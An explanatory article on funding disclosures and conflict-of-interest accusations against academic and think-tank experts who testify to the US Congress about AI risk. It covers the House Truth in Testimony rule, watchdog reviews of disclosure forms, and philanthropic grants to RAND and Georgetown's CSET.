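# Funding disclosures and conflict-of-interest charges against academic experts on AI risk in Congress

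## Expert witnesses, their funders and the meaning of a conflict of interest

Committees of the US Congress often invite researchers from universities and policy institutes to testify at public hearings on artificial intelligence (AI). Critics regularly accuse these researchers of speaking for whoever pays them. Some critics link those who warn of catastrophe to wealthy donors in the effective altruism movement and to Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Others link those who stress present harms, or who oppose regulation, to technology companies and their investors. Critics usually call this a conflict of interest, a term that has a more exact meaning in law and medical ethics than in political argument.

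### How a researcher comes to testify

Witnesses testify only by invitation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), committee staff look for suitable people and often interview them, and then the chair usually sends a formal letter of invitation. Most people accept gladly because a hearing lets them publicise their views. Committees generally aim for a range of views but are free to invite only one side. Minority-party senators can call their own witnesses on at least one day of hearings, but they seldom invoke that rule formally because the two parties typically agree on the witness list.

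So staff members often have a fair idea of an expert's views before the expert says a word in public. Anyone who suspects that money explains a piece of testimony has to reckon with this earlier choice, which the committee made. (A funder may still have helped to make that expert prominent enough to find.)

Congress needs outsiders because its members shape policy on everything from health care to national security without being experts in it (Ban, Park and You, 2025, *How Congress Gathers Information*). *How Are Politicians Informed?*, also by Ban, Park and You, counts 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 hearings between 1960 and 2018. Universities and think tanks supplied 8.45% of them, slightly less than corporations did and about a third of the federal bureaucracy's share. Committees turned to researchers more when they had no bill in front of them and were still learning about a subject, which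 was roughly the position with AI in early 2023.

In 1995 a new Republican majority in the House led a round of cuts that abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, Congress's own advisory body on science. Ban and colleagues found that the committees that had relied most on in-house information invited far fewer technical and scientific witnesses afterwards. Committees apparently need some expertise of their own to find outside experts.

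In *Scientists in Congress*, Ban, Park and You studied hearing transcripts from 1997 to 2018. They found that members of both parties grandstand more, performing for an audience instead of seeking information, when they question researchers. This is particularly true when the researchers come from think tanks and when the issue is polarised.

### The hearing of 8 March 2023

*Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' official transcript, shows two very different experts on one panel about three months after the release of ChatGPT. Jason Matheny, president of RAND, a nonprofit research organisation that manages four research centres for the federal government, spoke about national security. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, spoke about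 algorithms that decide who gets a job, a loan or parole. The third witness, Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, mostly shared Venkatasubramanian's emphasis.

Matheny made eight recommendations, including a regulatory framework for AI, possible tracking of high-performance computing hardware, security requirements in federal purchasing, and more spending on defence against engineered pathogens. Venkatasubramanian wanted a law covering any automated system that meaningfully affects people's rights, opportunities or access to services. Developers would have to test such a system, keep it from discriminating, limit its use of personal data, make it understandable and put humans in charge of it. The law would apply to private companies as well as government.

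Near the end of the hearing, the chairman, Gary Peters, asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-like abilities. "AGI does not keep me up at night," Venkatasubramanian replied. He said that more powerful systems would cause more severe versions of today's harms, and that rules written for the present would adjust. Matheny said he did not know how near AGI was, but that outside audits and control of the hardware supply chain made sense either way. Six weeks later, Matheny (2023) told a different Senate panel, in *Artificial Intelligence*, that the use of AI to develop new cyber and biological weapons did keep him up at night.

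Despite that exchange, both men thought Congress should act, and both wanted independent checks on AI systems and privacy protections. They disagreed about which harms should come first.

No senator asked any of the three witnesses who funded their work. Matheny touched on the subject once, when he proposed that leading AI experts from companies and universities advise the government part-time, "with appropriate checks on conflicts of interest". In the footnotes to his written statement, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023), he wrote that the opinions were his alone and that RAND avoids conflicts through staff training, project screening and mandatory disclosure. The footnotes name no private funder. The House's Truth in Testimony rule, which requires nongovernmental witnesses to disclose certain funding and positions before a hearing, did not apply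 in the Senate. It did cover a separate AI hearing that a subcommittee of the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability held the same day (*Advances in AI*, 2023).

The open dispute that morning was over the psychologist Jordan Peterson, whom Senator Ron Johnson, standing in as the senior Republican, had proposed as a late witness by video link. Peters answered that every witness had to appear in person and be interviewed by staff from both parties, and that Johnson had submitted the name only two business days before the hearing. Johnson called this a pretext and announced that no Republicans would attend. He also objected to the interviews, arguing that a minority witness's troubling background was the minority's problem and that the majority had no business vetting him. Under that approach, only the party that invited a witness would check his ties, and it has the least reason to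 publicise them.

### Three groups of experts

Matheny and Venkatasubramanian represent two of the three groups that compete for lawmakers' attention. Catastrophic-risk researchers focus their advice on the possibility of large-scale disaster from advanced AI. They tend to ask for licences for the most powerful models, safety tests by outsiders, and controls on advanced chips. The group includes Matheny and his RAND colleague Jeff Alstott, whom the U.S. Senate (2023) lists as a witness at another AI hearing that September.

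Present-harms researchers focus on harms from AI already in use, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. They ask for testing, transparency and enforcement for systems now on the market. Congress could in principle do what both groups want, but Venkatasubramanian doubted that it would. In Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), he argued that lawmakers give technology very little time, so that "we get one shot". A RAND spokesman replied in the same article that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects. Much of the bitterness between the two groups stems from disagreement over whether Congress's attention is really that scarce.

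Anti-regulation experts advise Congress against new binding rules on AI development, and many of them want a federal law that would override state rules. None sat on the March panel, though the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, sent a statement for the record. The House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *AI at a Crossroads* lists Adam Thierer and Kevin Frazier, both critics of state AI laws, as witnesses for a later hearing, in September 2025. The White House has taken a similar position. Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*, describes House Democrats pressing Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, over a campaign to thwart AI regulation in the states and abroad.

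These labels describe emphasis, and people straddle them. Matheny's proposed framework, for example, was to weigh civil liberties along with security.

### Effective altruism and the money behind AI research

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to highly effective charities. Part of the movement prioritizes risks from advanced AI. Many adherents also work at the leading AI companies, hoping to make the technology safe, so some people who warn about AI are close to its developers. By September 2026, Trump administration officials were attacking the movement by name.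 Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, called its ideology "dangerous".

Most accusations centre on the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). On 18 November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving. In its announcement, it said it had helped the couple give over $4 billion to causes ranging from malaria to farm animals, and that its work on AI safety began in 2015 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, which is why critics often complain about the philanthropy and the company together.

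University AI laboratories usually combine federal grants, from bodies such as the National Science Foundation, with foundation grants and company support. Companies provide sponsored projects, gifts, free computing time, and consulting fees that go to the professor personally. All of these funders have some stake in what Congress does, including the federal agencies, whose budgets Congress sets.

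### What counts as a conflict of interest

A conflict of interest exists when a secondary interest, such as money, could distort a person's judgment on a matter that others trust them to judge. This definition follows the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a 2009 text written for medicine, where the primary interest is, for instance, a patient's welfare. For an expert witness, the primary interest is presumably to answer the committee's question honestly and competently. Secondary interests include income, promotion, recognition and favours to friends, and most are legitimate. Policies concentrate on money mainly because it is easier to measure.

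A conflict of interest lies in a person's circumstances and exists whether or not they give in to it, so pointing it out does not accuse them of wrongdoing. The University of New Mexico likewise says in its policy that a finding of conflict does not imply that anyone acted unethically.

As Rodwin reads the legal tradition in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine*, a person has a conflict of interest only if they have an obligation to serve someone or perform a role, and incentives or divided loyalties encourage them to breach it. This condition matters at hearings because witnesses appear in different roles. At a House hearing in June 2023, an investor and the head of the AI company Hugging Face were on the same panel as Matheny and a Harvard researcher (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Nobody expects a chief executive to be neutral about the industry that pays him, but the researchers came as independent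 experts, and an undisclosed interest could compromise that role.

It is more useful to separate actual conflicts of interest from apparent ones by whether the relationship exists or an outsider wrongly supposes it does. People usually call a conflict "actual" only once money has changed someone's judgment, but the National Academies text treats that as a different offence, such as misconduct. Matheny joined a trust connected with Anthropic in September 2023, after his March testimony, so explaining the testimony by that seat identifies only an apparent conflict. But he had earlier founded a Georgetown research centre with Open Philanthropy's money, and that relationship did exist when he testified.

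A conflict of interest can be personal or institutional. Shares and consulting fees benefit the expert personally. A grant to a university or think tank pays for staff and projects, and may give the institution an interest that conflicts with its mission of open inquiry. The two kinds of conflict are hard to separate for the head of an institution, who is judged partly on its budget.

Writers disagree about whether a strong prior conviction counts as a conflict of interest. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Conflict of interest* includes an "ideological interest" among the secondary interests. Rodwin objects that every possible source of bias would then become a conflict of interest, and the term would no longer distinguish one kind of bias from another. He adds that most writers who broaden the term this way want more tolerance for conflicts in general, on the reasoning that if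 we accept convictions, we should accept fees too. The narrower usage seems better for congressional testimony, because listeners can generally recognize a witness's conviction from the testimony itself but cannot detect a grant that way. The conviction may also be the reason the witness was invited. Any senator who listened to Venkatasubramanian's opening statement, for example, knew that he was urging Congress to enact ideas from a document he had helped to write.

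Three other charges are often also called conflicts of interest, and each needs its own kind of evidence. Bias is skewed judgment, whatever the cause, and one finds it by examining the reasoning. Dishonesty means saying what one does not believe, which the oath at the March hearing was meant to prevent. Regulatory capture is an outcome in which rules serve the companies they are meant to restrain, and even wholly sincere advice can lead to it. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued in the Politico article that licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply with it. A spokesman for Open Philanthropy answered that rules aimed at the most advanced models would burden those same companies and help smaller rivals. One could settle their disagreement without knowing who had paid either of them.

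### Three test cases

Under the National Academies scheme, the severity of a conflict also depends on how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. The likelihood rises with the value of the interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the person's freedom to make decisions unchecked. The harm depends on what is at stake, how many people a bad judgment would affect, and whether anyone independent reviews that judgment.

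A professor who owns shares in an AI company and testifies on a licensing bill has a clear personal financial conflict. How serious it is depends on the size of the holding relative to a professor's ordinary income, so a few hundred dollars in a broad fund hardly matters, while a founder's stake matters a lot. If she argues for a rule that would lower the share price, she still has a conflict, but her testimony is poor evidence of bias. She can disclose the shares or sell them.

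The second professor owns no shares, but one foundation pays for nearly his whole laboratory. He gains no income from it, but his doctoral students and staff depend on the next renewal for their jobs, and a long relationship carries more risk than a single grant. Open Philanthropy's spokesman told Politico that it was "misguided" to think the funder or its grantees were after financial gain. That may well be right about the funder, but the laboratory still depends on its money. University review of the grant terms would reduce the conflict, as would a second funder. The same conflict arises if the sole funder is a technology company, or a federal agency whose budget is the subject of the hearing. The professor's conflict is harder to remove than the shareholder's, even where it is milder, because he has no shares to sell.

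The third professor takes no outside money and has believed for thirty years either that advanced AI will end in disaster or that such talk is nonsense. She has a conflict of interest by the journalists' definition but not by Rodwin's, which gives the better answer even though she may be the most biased of the three. If she earns a living from her conviction, through book royalties or a paid institute, she also has an ordinary financial interest, and the first two cases apply. Otherwise the committee would learn nothing from a disclosure form. It would be helped by another witness who disagrees with her, with the two seated, as the Congressional Research Service describes, so that one can respond to the other's arguments.

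## What House witnesses must disclose and what the rule leaves out

Before a House hearing, outside experts fill in a disclosure form that covers money from governments and little else. House committees collect it under clause 2(g)(5) of House Rule XI, the Truth in Testimony rule. The disclosure is meant to help committee members evaluate a witness's views and remarks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015). Most accusations in the AI debate concern foundation grants, company gifts, consulting fees or shares, none of which the rule requires a witness to list.

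### The rule as it stands

The current disclosure rule is in the House rules for the 119th Congress, which runs until January 2027 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* explains it clause by clause (Hudiburg, 2025). The rule applies to anyone who appears "in a non-governmental capacity", so a professor or a think-tank president has to file disclosures and a cabinet secretary does not. The witness sends the committee a written statement in advance, along with a curriculum vitae and disclosures of certain payments and positions.

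House witnesses must disclose federal grants and contracts, including subgrants and subcontracts that reach them through another institution. They must also disclose contracts, grants and payments that originate with a foreign government. They report the amount and source of federal money, and the amount and country of origin of foreign money. The rule sets no minimum, so in principle even a grant of a few hundred dollars belongs on the form.

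Witnesses must report this money only if it went to them or "an entity represented by the witness", arrived within the past 36 months, and is "related to the subject matter of the hearing". The rule does not define "related", and the witness makes the first judgment. A grant to make language models more reliable is clearly related to a hearing on AI safety, but honest professors could disagree about whether a grant to recognise crop diseases in photographs is.

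The witness must also disclose whether he or she is a fiduciary of any organisation with an interest in the hearing's subject. In law, a fiduciary is usually someone with a duty to act for another's benefit, but the rule uses the term more broadly. Its open-ended list includes directors, officers, advisors and resident agents, who accept legal papers on a company's behalf. This is the only question on the form that can require a witness to name a private company, and the witness need not say what the position pays.

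Committees must publish the disclosures online 24 hours before the witness appears "to the extent practicable", and no later than one day afterwards. They may black out details to protect the witness's privacy or security. If a form goes online the day after a hearing, outsiders can't use it to suggest questions for the witness.

The rule exempts the Appropriations Committee's hearings on the overall budget. Other committees may add their own requirements if these are consistent with House rules. Hudiburg writes that the Natural Resources Committee requires witnesses to disclose litigation involving the federal government, and that the Foreign Affairs Committee asks about foreign government money that a witness is still negotiating. A committee could presumably ask about private grants in the same way, without an amendment to Rule XI.

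Committees can also waive the advance written statement, for instance when they invite a witness at short notice. Because the disclosures are formally part of that statement, a waiver may well delay them too.

### How the rule grew

The House added advance written statements from witnesses to its rules in 1971. The House's *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives* records that the provision was rewritten in January 1997 so that committees would obtain a curriculum vitae and a disclosure of federal grants and contracts from each nongovernmental witness.

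That question is useful at a hearing on a spending programme, where a witness who urges Congress to renew the programme may also benefit from it. It is less useful at a hearing on AI regulation, where companies and private donors often have more at stake than federal grantees do. In 2011 the House told committees to publish the disclosures electronically and allowed them to remove private details.

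In 2014 Eric Lipton, Brooke Williams and Nicholas Confessore reported in the New York Times that foreign governments were giving money to prominent Washington think tanks. Jackie Speier, a California Democrat, then proposed that witnesses disclose such money. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, recounts this in *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?* Speier acknowledged that the funding might not distort testimony, but argued that members needed to know about it to assess potential conflicts.

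The House adopted the change in January 2015, in a weaker form than Speier had intended. The amendment extended the disclosure rule to money from foreign governments, but witnesses had to report only money related to the hearing's subject, so they no longer had to disclose unrelated federal grants.

In January 2021, the House added a question about fiduciary positions to its witness disclosures. Katie Porter, a California Democrat, proposed the question, and the House adopted it as part of its rules for the new Congress. *Rules Package Closes Witness Conflicts Loophole* (Shaw, 2021) illustrates the earlier gap with testimony by Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense, who told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2019 that it was time to "double down" on NATO. Flournoy disclosed her old Pentagon post and her consulting firm, but not her seat on the board of Booz Allen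 Hamilton, a contractor for a NATO agency.

The 2021 package made three smaller changes. It added foreign grants to the foreign contracts and payments that witnesses already had to list, and it set the 24-hour target for publication. It also set the look-back period at 36 months for everyone, which lengthened it for most witnesses. The old period covered the current calendar year and the two before it, so it was about two years for someone testifying in January and about three for someone testifying in December.

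The rule's text has not changed in substance since 2021. The Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)* (2025) lists no amendment to witness disclosure. The House did renew an instruction to its officers to improve the online repository of disclosure forms. Some members have examined foreign money by other means. On 10 September 2026, the House Science Committee announced that its chairman, Brian Babin, and a colleague, Rich McCormick, were looking into foreign influence on American AI and energy policy.

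### Testifying in an individual capacity

An expert who represents no organisation has to report only money that he or she received. This individual-capacity exemption can keep an employer's grants off the form. POGO reported that the House Rules Committee had given some think tanks this reading as guidance. A committee spokesman said that the requirement depends on the invitation, and that an expert asked to testify in an individual capacity need not disclose the institution's funding. The staff who pick the witness therefore also decide, perhaps without much thought, how much the public will learn about the witness's employer.

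Witnesses from the Brookings Institution, one of the largest think tanks in Washington, testified before the Foreign Affairs Committee seven times between 2016 and 2018. They told the committee that their testimony represented their personal views, but in six of the seven cases they answered yes to the question about foreign government money, "out of an abundance of caution", and linked to Brookings's donor lists. Those lists give donations only in ranges, the top one being $2 million and above, and would not have satisfied the rule if it had applied. Brookings told POGO that donors have no say in what it publishes and that no single donor supplies more than 5% of its funding.

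POGO called the exemption a huge loophole. Committees introduce exempt witnesses by their institutional titles, and the witnesses often cite their institutions' work, so they benefit from the prestige of the affiliation without having to make the disclosures.

In practice, the exemption lets witnesses leave out money that bears on the hearing. A computer scientist should not have to answer for every federal grant to her university's hospital, but she wouldn't have to even without the exemption, because only related money has counted since 2015. The exemption does save a large university some tedious bookkeeping, but that is a much weaker reason for having it than sparing witnesses irrelevant disclosures.

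Naz Durakoglu's case shows how little interest a committee may take in correcting a disclosure. Durakoglu, then at the Atlantic Council, another think tank, testified in 2017 at a hearing on Turkish democracy and said her views were her own. The council's annual report listed a Turkish government agency as a donor of between $25,000 and $49,999. According to the council, she did not know this when she filled in her disclosure form. She later tried to amend it, but the subcommittee's staff considered a correction unnecessary, and impossible because the form was already in the record.

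Porter's amendment narrowed this exemption but did not close it, contrary to the headline on Shaw's article. A board member or adviser must now disclose the post even when testifying in a personal capacity. A salaried researcher who sits on no board would normally report no such post, and the employer's grants would still stay off the form. Shaw also wrote that witnesses "routinely flout" the rule by claiming to testify only for themselves. That charge is unfair to those who were following the Rules Committee's guidance.

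### What watchdogs found in the forms

POGO examined all publicly available forms from nongovernmental witnesses before the House Foreign Affairs, Armed Services and Appropriations committees, and reported results for 2016 to 2018. It compared think-tank witnesses' answers with the donor information their institutions published, then asked the institutions to explain the gaps.

| Committee | Nongovernmental witnesses without a form | What the forms showed about related foreign funding |
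|---|---|---|
| Foreign Affairs | About 10% did not file | 77% of witnesses filed a form and reported none |
| Armed Services | About 77% had no form online | No comparable figure |
| Appropriations | About 26% did not file | Seven witnesses (4%) reported some, and three of them gave the required details |

The Armed Services figure probably reflects the committee's handling of forms more than its witnesses' conduct, and a missing form is poor evidence that a witness hid something. The committee told POGO that it had not posted every form it received, and it put at least three online after POGO asked. Reporters at the Investigative Reporting Workshop had similar trouble building a database of House witnesses from 2011 to 2018. They found forms in the official repository under the wrong label or the wrong witness's name, and others that committees had updated well after the hearing. They checked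 their data for accuracy but could not guarantee that it was complete.

When witnesses did file forms, what they disclosed depended heavily on the word "related". No Atlantic Council witness before the three committees reported any related foreign funding. Yet the council's annual report for 2017–2018 listed more than a dozen foreign governments or state-owned companies that gave at least $25,000 a year, and the United Arab Emirates alone gave at least $1 million. Some of these answers may have been correct, since a hearing on reforming the National Security Council has no obvious connection to any one foreign donor. The same witnesses also reported no federal money, which is harder to explain at hearings on defence and foreign policy, because the annual report named six US government offices as major donors, including every military branch.

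Witnesses from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee 21 times. They reported related foreign money six times and none 14 times, and one form was missing. A 2016 form listed a combined $1,739,500 from Japan, Taiwan and Vietnam since 2014. POGO credited CSIS with regularly giving details but objected that it lumped countries together when the rule calls for separate amounts.

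POGO disclosed at the end of the article that Mandy Smithberger, one of its directors, had worked for Speier on the proposed rule change. Her involvement does not affect the counts, which anyone could check against the repository, but it may have affected the choice of words such as "huge loophole". A bigger limitation is that the review predates the 2021 amendments and covers committees that deal mainly with defence, foreign policy and spending, so its percentages cannot simply be applied to AI hearings.

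One of the three committees, Armed Services, held a hearing on AI soon afterwards. In September 2020 Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, testified to one of its subcommittees about AI in national security. He sat on the board of Raytheon, which had AI-related contracts with the Defense Department. Shaw could not tell whether Work had told the subcommittee about that post, because Work's disclosure form was not online. Under the rule in force since 2021, Work would have had to disclose the post whatever capacity he claimed to be testifying in, and the subcommittee would have had to publish his answer.

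### Weak penalties

POGO found no penalty for breaking the rule, apart from the risk that a member might criticise the witness on the House floor. That somewhat understates the risk today, because the U.S. House of Representatives' standard *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* warns that knowingly giving a committee false material information, or knowingly concealing such information, is a crime. The warning is a serious deterrent to lying, but it hardly affects a witness who sincerely thinks a grant is unrelated. A witness can also leave out a private foundation's grant and still answer every question on the form truthfully.

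House members have a very limited procedural remedy for a defective hearing. A member can raise a point of order, a formal objection that the House is breaking its own rules. But members can object to a bill on this ground only if they belong to the committee that reported it, and only if someone raised the point in that committee in good time and the committee handled it improperly. A successful objection could send the bill back to committee. Many AI hearings concern no particular bill, so this remedy does not apply to them.

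Armed Services, Foreign Affairs, Ways and Means and a few other committees have a more direct sanction. Their rules let them exclude a witness who submits no written statement. But this power is meant for missing statements, not incomplete disclosures, and a chair who has invited an expert has little reason to use it.

### No equivalent rule in the Senate

Rule XI binds only House committees. POGO found no similar rule in the Senate and urged senators to adopt one. The 2021 amendments and the 2025 rules package applied only to the House, so they did not close this gap. A Senate committee can still ask a witness about funding, but Rule XI does not require the witness to volunteer that information.

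Aleksander Madry, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, testified at the House's AI hearing on 8 March 2023. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* (2023) for that hearing required him to state whether he represented himself or an organisation, and whether he was a fiduciary of any organisation with an interest in the hearing's subject. Matheny testified before the U.S. Senate that day, so the House rule did not apply to him until three months later, when he testified in the House on much the same subject.

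### A worked example

A House committee invites a hypothetical computer scientist at a private university to testify about safety tests for AI models, and she represents the university. She leads a project on testing methods with a $600,000 grant from the National Science Foundation and a $2 million grant from an American foundation. The British government has given her laboratory £200,000 for related work. All three grants arrived within the past 36 months. She also owns $150,000 of shares in an AI start-up and sits on the advisory board of a second AI company. Last year a third company paid her $20,000 for a speech.

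She must list the amount and source of the National Science Foundation grant, and the amount and country of origin of the British grant. She must also disclose the advisory post, because the rule counts advisors as fiduciaries. She can leave out the foundation grant, although it is more than three times the size of the federal one and pays for the same project. She can also leave out the shares and the speaking fee. If she held shares in the company she advises, a reader could learn from the form that she advises the company, but not that she owns shares in it.

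Strictly speaking, a witness who represents her university must list her own grants and any related federal or foreign money that went to her colleagues. At a large research university this could mean many entries, which gives her a practical reason to prefer an invitation in her own name.

Suppose she gets one. Universities normally receive research grants on their professors' behalf, so the rule, read literally, no longer requires her to list either government grant. A careful witness would probably list them anyway, and she would have to if the money had come to her personally, as a fellowship might. She must still list the advisory post in either case, because that question covers her own positions. If a Senate committee invites her instead, Rule XI does not require her to disclose anything.

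| Item | House, for the university | House, for herself | Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600,000 National Science Foundation grant | Yes, with amount and source | Only if she is the recipient | No |
| $2 million grant from a US foundation | No | No | No |
| £200,000 British government grant | Yes, with amount and country | Only if she is the recipient | No |
| $150,000 of start-up shares | No | No | No |
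| Seat on a company's advisory board | Yes, without the pay | Yes, without the pay | No |
| $20,000 speaking fee from a company | No | No | No |

House witnesses must submit a curriculum vitae, and hers may fill some of the gaps, since academics often list their grants there, including private ones. But the rule does not specify what it must contain, so the foundation grant appears only if she chooses to mention it.

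The disclosure rule tends to favor witnesses with private funding. A professor whose whole laboratory depends on one foundation or technology company can truthfully report no payments. A colleague with five separate federal grants must list them all and looks more beholden to funders, even though no single funder could close his laboratory. This applies equally to a catastrophic-risk researcher funded by a philanthropist and an anti-regulation expert whose institute depends on corporate donations.

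### The form at actual AI hearings

The House Science Committee lists five witnesses for the hearing of 22 June 2023: Matheny of RAND; Shahin Farshchi, a general partner at the investment firm Lux Capital; Clement Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face; Rumman Chowdhury, a fellow at Harvard University; and Dewey Murdick, executive director of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. All five were nongovernmental, but the rule required quite different disclosures from them.

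Matheny (2023) presented his testimony, *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, under RAND's name. If that made him RAND's representative, he had to report its related federal grants and contracts, which could be substantial. Murdick was in a similar position regarding any related federal money at Georgetown. Both men also ran organisations with an interest in AI policy, so the question about fiduciary positions applied to them. No question on the form covered Open Philanthropy's support for RAND or the Georgetown centre.

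The committee had already printed beside the two businessmen's names that Delangue was an officer of an AI company and Farshchi a partner in an investment firm, so the rule added almost nothing. It might have helped members more to know which AI companies Lux Capital had invested in, but Farshchi had no duty to list them. The fiduciary question is most useful for witnesses like Flournoy and Work, who each held a company post that their introductions left out.

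Chowdhury's disclosure duties depended on whom she represented. A fellow has to report Harvard's grants only if she speaks for Harvard. A private donor to her programme would not appear in the disclosure in either case.

Members could have asked the witnesses about private funding, either during the hearing or in writing afterwards. Matheny, Farshchi, Delangue and Murdick all answered written questions for the record.

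Asad Ramzanali, a technology-policy specialist, completed a June 2025 *Truth-in-Testimony Disclosure Form* (Ramzanali, 2025) for a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee hearing on AI. He entered "N/A" for government money. The next item is a yes-or-no question about fiduciary positions, followed by a request to attach a curriculum vitae. The form has no line between these items for naming the organisation concerned, so a witness who ticks yes can leave readers to search the curriculum vitae for it.

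Another witness's form from the same day, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Witness Disclosure Requirement* (2025), gives the full wording of the money question. The question covers federal grants and contracts, and foreign government contracts and payments, received since 1 January 2020. That period is well over five years, compared with 36 months in the rule. But the committee still used the older phrase "contracts or payments" for foreign money, without the word "grants" that the House had added in 2021. The omission may not matter much, since most people would regard a grant as a payment.

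The same form lets anyone who testifies for a federal, state or local government body skip the questions on money and positions. Read literally, this might allow a professor sent by a state university to skip both, but not one sent by a private university.

Ramzanali answered the committee's question completely by writing "N/A", which means that he had no related federal or foreign government money to report. The answer does not show who paid for his work, since he could have written the same thing if the money had come from a technology company, a foundation worried about catastrophe, or a university's endowment.

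## Philanthropic grants to researchers who warn of catastrophe

In late 2023, Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon published a series of articles tracing grants from Open Philanthropy to think tanks and university centres whose staff were advising Congress on AI. House disclosure forms would not have shown this money. Later accusations against catastrophic-risk researchers often cite his reporting. The grants are real, and Open Philanthropy lists many of them on its website, but it is much harder to show that they changed what anyone told Congress.

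### The grants and the funder's own records

Politico published the central article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, on 13 October 2023. It reported that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had received $55 million ahead of its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. Open Philanthropy supplied almost all of CSET's funding. RAND had received $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on risks from advanced AI, and $10 million in May for biosecurity, a field that overlaps with fears of AI-designed weapons. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that organised a public letter in May 2023 about the "risk of extinction from AI", had received $5.2 million late in 2022. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had received several grants, including one in 2020 that went specifically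 to its researcher Paul Scharre, who later called for licensing advanced AI.

Two other sources confirm Politico's figures for CSET. Granted AI, a grants database, reproduces the funder's page, which gives $55 million over five years. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) puts the total for 2019 to 2021 at $97 million, the sum of Politico's two amounts.

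The funder's records of its grants to RAND differ from Politico's account. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* records the $5.5 million gift, which Matheny assigned to a technology-policy training programme and a research fund on emerging technology and security. Politico described the gift using the funder's name for the budget area, "potential risks from advanced AI", which made it sound narrower than it was. Open Philanthropy lists $14 million for biosecurity, while Politico had reported $10 million. The funder may have increased that gift after the article came out.

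RAND continued to receive grants after the article. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records another $10.5 million in October 2023, the month of publication. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* (2024) records $2.5 million, and Open Philanthropy then gave $6 million for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025) records another $2.5 million.

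| Date of gift to RAND | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Policy training programme and research fund |
| 2023 | $14 million (Politico: $10 million) | Biosecurity research and training |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Emerging-technology initiatives |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Policy training programme and research fund |
| After July 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center |
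| May 2025 | $2.5 million | Training, graduate school, China research centre and research fund |

These gifts total $41 million. A second funder with similar concerns, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, then gave $1 million in 2025 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center*.

CSET depended on Open Philanthropy far more than RAND did, since RAND also runs four research centres for the federal government. Without Open Philanthropy's money, RAND would have lost some programmes, but CSET might have closed. RAND's gifts were unusually personal, though, because the funder let Matheny decide how to spend them. This gave Open Philanthropy less control over individual projects and tied the money closely to one man who testifies before Congress. Open Philanthropy said it made the first gift because Matheny's earlier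 work in government and at CSET had impressed its staff. According to Open Philanthropy, it had previously given RAND a planning grant of $30,751 for a researcher studying how to assure that AI systems work as intended.

### What the funded witnesses asked for

Three people from these institutions testified about AI in 2023, and they did not ask for the same things.

Matheny appeared before the House Science Committee on 22 June, two months after the first large gift to RAND. In his written statement, he asked for prize competitions, more resources for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and research into testing AI systems and building controls into chips. He also wanted risk assessments before companies train models and safety tests before they release them. Under his proposals, companies would have to report clusters of more than about 1,000 AI chips, training runs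 above 10^26 operations, and models with more than 100 billion parameters (adjustable numbers).

Politico reported that Matheny recommended licensing to the House Science Committee. His written statement doesn't include this recommendation, but he may have made it aloud. In the hearing transcript, the investor Shahin Farshchi refers to an earlier conversation about "licensing versus registration". That August, Matheny proposed a regulatory framework in the Washington Post, and GlobeSt's *A Roadmap for Regulating Generative AI* (2023) summarises it. He warned that a stolen or leaked model might be impossible to contain, and gave the example of a Meta model that had leaked online earlier that year. RAND's *To Regulate AI, Start with the Supply Chain* (2023) repeats this example.

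Alstott went further before a Senate subcommittee on 19 September. Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, asked for six measures:

- reporting, cybersecurity and customer checks for clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips;
- security rules to stop the theft of models trained with more than 10^26 operations;
- independent assessment of those models, as the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches, with unsafe ones held back until their developers fix them;
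- a safe harbour in which companies and government could share safety problems;
- customer checks by firms that sell synthetic DNA or the machines that make it;
- screening of synthetic genetic material for dangerous sequences.

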